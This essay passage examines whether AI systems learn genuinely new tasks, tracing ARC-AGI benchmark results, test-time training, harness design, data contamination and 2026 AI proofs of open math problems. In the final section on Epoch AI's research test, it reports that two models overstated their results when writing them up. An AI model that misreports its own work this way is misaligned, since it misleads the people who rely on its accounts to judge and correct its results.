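Chollet built a test to tell these two abilities apart. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, dates from 2019 and consists of small puzzles, each with its own rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A puzzle has two to six demonstrations, each a pair of grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind, with digits for colours, 0 for an empty cell, and slashes between rows:

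| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 030 / 000 / 500 | 000 / 000 / 530 |
| Second demonstration | 200 / 004 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 204 |
| Test | 700 / 000 / 106 | ? |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid, the 7 has a 1 beneath it, so it stops above the 1, and the answer is 000 / 700 / 106. Neither demonstration includes a blocked cell. The rule "write each column's colour in the bottom row" fits both demonstrations but doesn't cover a column with two colours. People easily work out what to do in this case because they know how objects fall. Chollet limited the puzzles to such basic knowledge, including counting and symmetry, so that a solver would gain little from having read the internet.

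In the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet distinguished between retrieving a stored program and putting together a new one. He said that language models fine-tuned on particular puzzles easily handled small variations on them. He concluded that the models could read the grids and carry out the rules but lacked a way to find an unfamiliar rule. He doubted that any language model would reach 80% within a year, and if one did after training on millions of similar puzzles, he would still call it memorisation. To change his mind, he wanted "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts, as it works, to something truly new to it.

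The first strong case came in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models never had. He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles.

A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and the original became known as ARC-AGI-1. Volunteers with no training could solve every new puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and the best scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

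### Training again on each puzzle

Some of the best ARC systems keep training during the test, using the demonstrations as data, rather than relying on in-context learning to pick up the new rule. Rotating every grid in a puzzle or swapping two colours throughout usually leaves a rule that still makes sense, so a few demonstrations yield hundreds of training examples. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to this one puzzle, and the system then produces its answer.

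Jack Cole's system, which Chollet and Patel discussed in 2024, reached about 35% with only 240 million parameters. Chollet said such a system would get 1% or 2% without training on the test puzzle. He objected to the millions of artificial puzzles in its earlier training but welcomed the test-time training, because it let the model change in response to something new.

Later systems needed far less preparation. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle, with no other data. It looks for the shortest joint description of the network and the grids, and uses that description to fill in the missing grid. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million parameters and refines its answer repeatedly. Both won 2025 paper awards from ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contest.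 Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as pictures and used a standard vision transformer. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, spent the 67 cents training a small transformer for an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
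| Hu and colleagues' vision transformer | 60% | 11% |
| Cognizant's transformer, 75 million parameters | 76% | 17% |

These results contradict Chollet's 2017 claim that gradient descent needs a dense sample of inputs. CompressARC infers a rule from a handful of grids by minimising description length, the kind of objective that gradient descent failed to minimise for parity. Its successes also depend on an architecture built for coloured grids. Vakde remarks that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a model trained on the latter mostly has to recombine concepts from its training. On ARC-AGI-2, where the combinations are harder, all the small models did much worse.

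The 2026 contest closed much of that gap. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. According to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen's system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. It therefore couldn't look up answers or use a large commercial model. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

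Nobody outside the organisation had seen the private puzzles, so a system could not have memorised their answers. It could still have practised extensively on the same kind of puzzle, since the format had been public for seven years. Chollet's 2024 objection still applies to that practice, but it is weaker now because the number of possible rules is enormous, and a system that finds nine in ten new ones is doing more than retrieving stored solutions.

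### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that each have several levels. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by acting.

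The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. If people take h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)², up to 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. A model that finished every level of every game, but always took ten times as many actions as people, would score 1%.

The score also depends on which people set the standard. The news site The Decoder reported at the launch that h was the second-best result among ten players. By that measure, most people score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, the same as someone who always needs 1.44 times as many actions as the standard. ARC Prize's September comparison of GPT-6 Astra with people instead used the median player among those who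 completed the level.

At first the models hardly scored at all. Their results on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish then rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
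| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's actions back to the game. The two harnesses in the table differ in what they keep from one action to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

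OpenAI had learned in July that this mattered. Its harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output to a sixth. Chollet accepted the changes because, as he explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but not to general settings that every customer can use.

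The retained reasoning is a confound when comparing models on equal terms. It is much less of a problem when testing whether a model can learn a new game, because the model produced that reasoning itself while playing. A learner that loses its conclusions after each action is like Kirsch's LSTM. GPT-6 Astra's scores are consistent with this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of at least 96.7% with the provider adapter at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness at the lowest level.

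At its highest effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It made up a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours that identify two mechanisms. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. It still doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

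### How new the games were

A model can only show that it learns new tasks if the tasks are new to it, and there is some doubt about whether they were in the 2026 results. ARC data appear to be well represented in large models' training data. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a model that used the standard names for ARC's colour codes in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

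In the spring, ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, they kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. In another game, Opus 4.7 found within six actions how to rotate a container and pour paint from it, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. Similarly, Yadlowsky's models could handle lines and sine waves separately but not their sums.

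In July, Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning and noted that the model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises another possibility, that Anthropic trained the model on similar games. Anthropic could have done this without seeing the secret games, because it developed Opus 5 after the format became public.

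The same article gives results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the results can't establish how Anthropic trained the model.

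The results would still be valuable if the models had trained on many similar games, since Kirsch and colleagues used this kind of training to get a transformer to learn unseen tasks. The more important question is how widely the resulting ability generalizes, and in July it generalized less widely than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. The published Witness results don't include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so they can't show whether the later gains are equally narrow.

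### Writing the algorithm down

A model that can write and run code doesn't need to hold the algorithm in its weights. For long addition, it can write a short loop that applies the carry rule instead of carrying digits itself. The model still has to find the right program, but the computer then executes it exactly.

Several ARC systems work this way. The Decoder describes a system from the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it on the demonstrations and correct any errors. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also trains its language model on its own past searches and reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

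For the games, Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program. The harness compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program if they don't match. Once they do, the model plans its actions by trying them out in the program. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with Schema, compared with 13% with the standard harness. The 95% is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues replayed the games that went badly at a higher setting and kept the better score. The model's parameters were the same with both harnesses, so the gain came entirely from how the system used the model.

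A harness can also add human knowledge that the model lacks. The Decoder mentions one harness with which a model scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on a new one. Schema's division of labour is more general, since the model writes each game's rules itself. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, had earlier won a mid-year prize with an entry that also relied on the model, letting an open model with 27 billion parameters write its own code. ARC Prize reports that the team found that adding hand-made tools lowered the score.

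GPT-6 Astra built its own tools when it had the chance. ARC Prize reports that, for a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting and another for predicting patrols. A fourth program checked those predictions against the screen. Writing these programs is closer to ordinary software engineering than to the curve-fitting Chollet described in 2017, although gradient descent produced the model that wrote them.

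Program search can also solve some puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53%. The two systems evidently solve partly different puzzles, which supports Chollet's preference for hybrids. But systems in which a trained model proposes the programs did far better.

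Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that in an experiment at MIT in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra built a working game-playing network by choosing the weights directly, without gradient descent. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights in a small language model, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of that gain came from fixing a fault that made the model repeat itself, so Astra hadn't taught it any new mathematics. Earlier researchers had set weights by hand to show that a network could run an algorithm that training had failed to find. A trained model can now do some of that work, which gives another way to find solutions that gradient descent doesn't reach directly.

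### Open problems and new training methods

Unsolved math problems are a good test of novelty because the training data can't contain the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. According to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, the mathematicians involved coordinated the work but didn't contribute expert ideas. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

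Alpöge and Claude collaborated on the Riemann proof. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and over about six weeks Claude contributed several surprising steps that turned out to be crucial. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups declared full confidence in it a day later.

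Such proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that models generalise only to inputs close to their training data. The individual steps may resemble known mathematics, but the proof requires a sequence of them that no mathematician had found in 167 years. Such proofs are weaker evidence that models can learn from little experience, the ability Chollet wanted to measure, because Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages.

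In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested two models on machine learning research by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines, so ability in mathematics evidently doesn't carry over in full. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. A proof checker identifies the exact step that is wrong, and a model can use it any number of times, whereas a training experiment is slow and gives noisy results. If a model gets half the questions right on a 1,000-question test, chance alone typically shifts the score by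 about 1.6 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably reveal a one-point improvement. A researcher has to decide which small differences to pursue, and the overstated write-ups suggest that the models were bad at this.

Developers may also have trained these models much more heavily on mathematics, where they can reward correct answers automatically. Epoch's experiment can't separate that explanation from the first, and it covers only one method and two models that have since been replaced. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.
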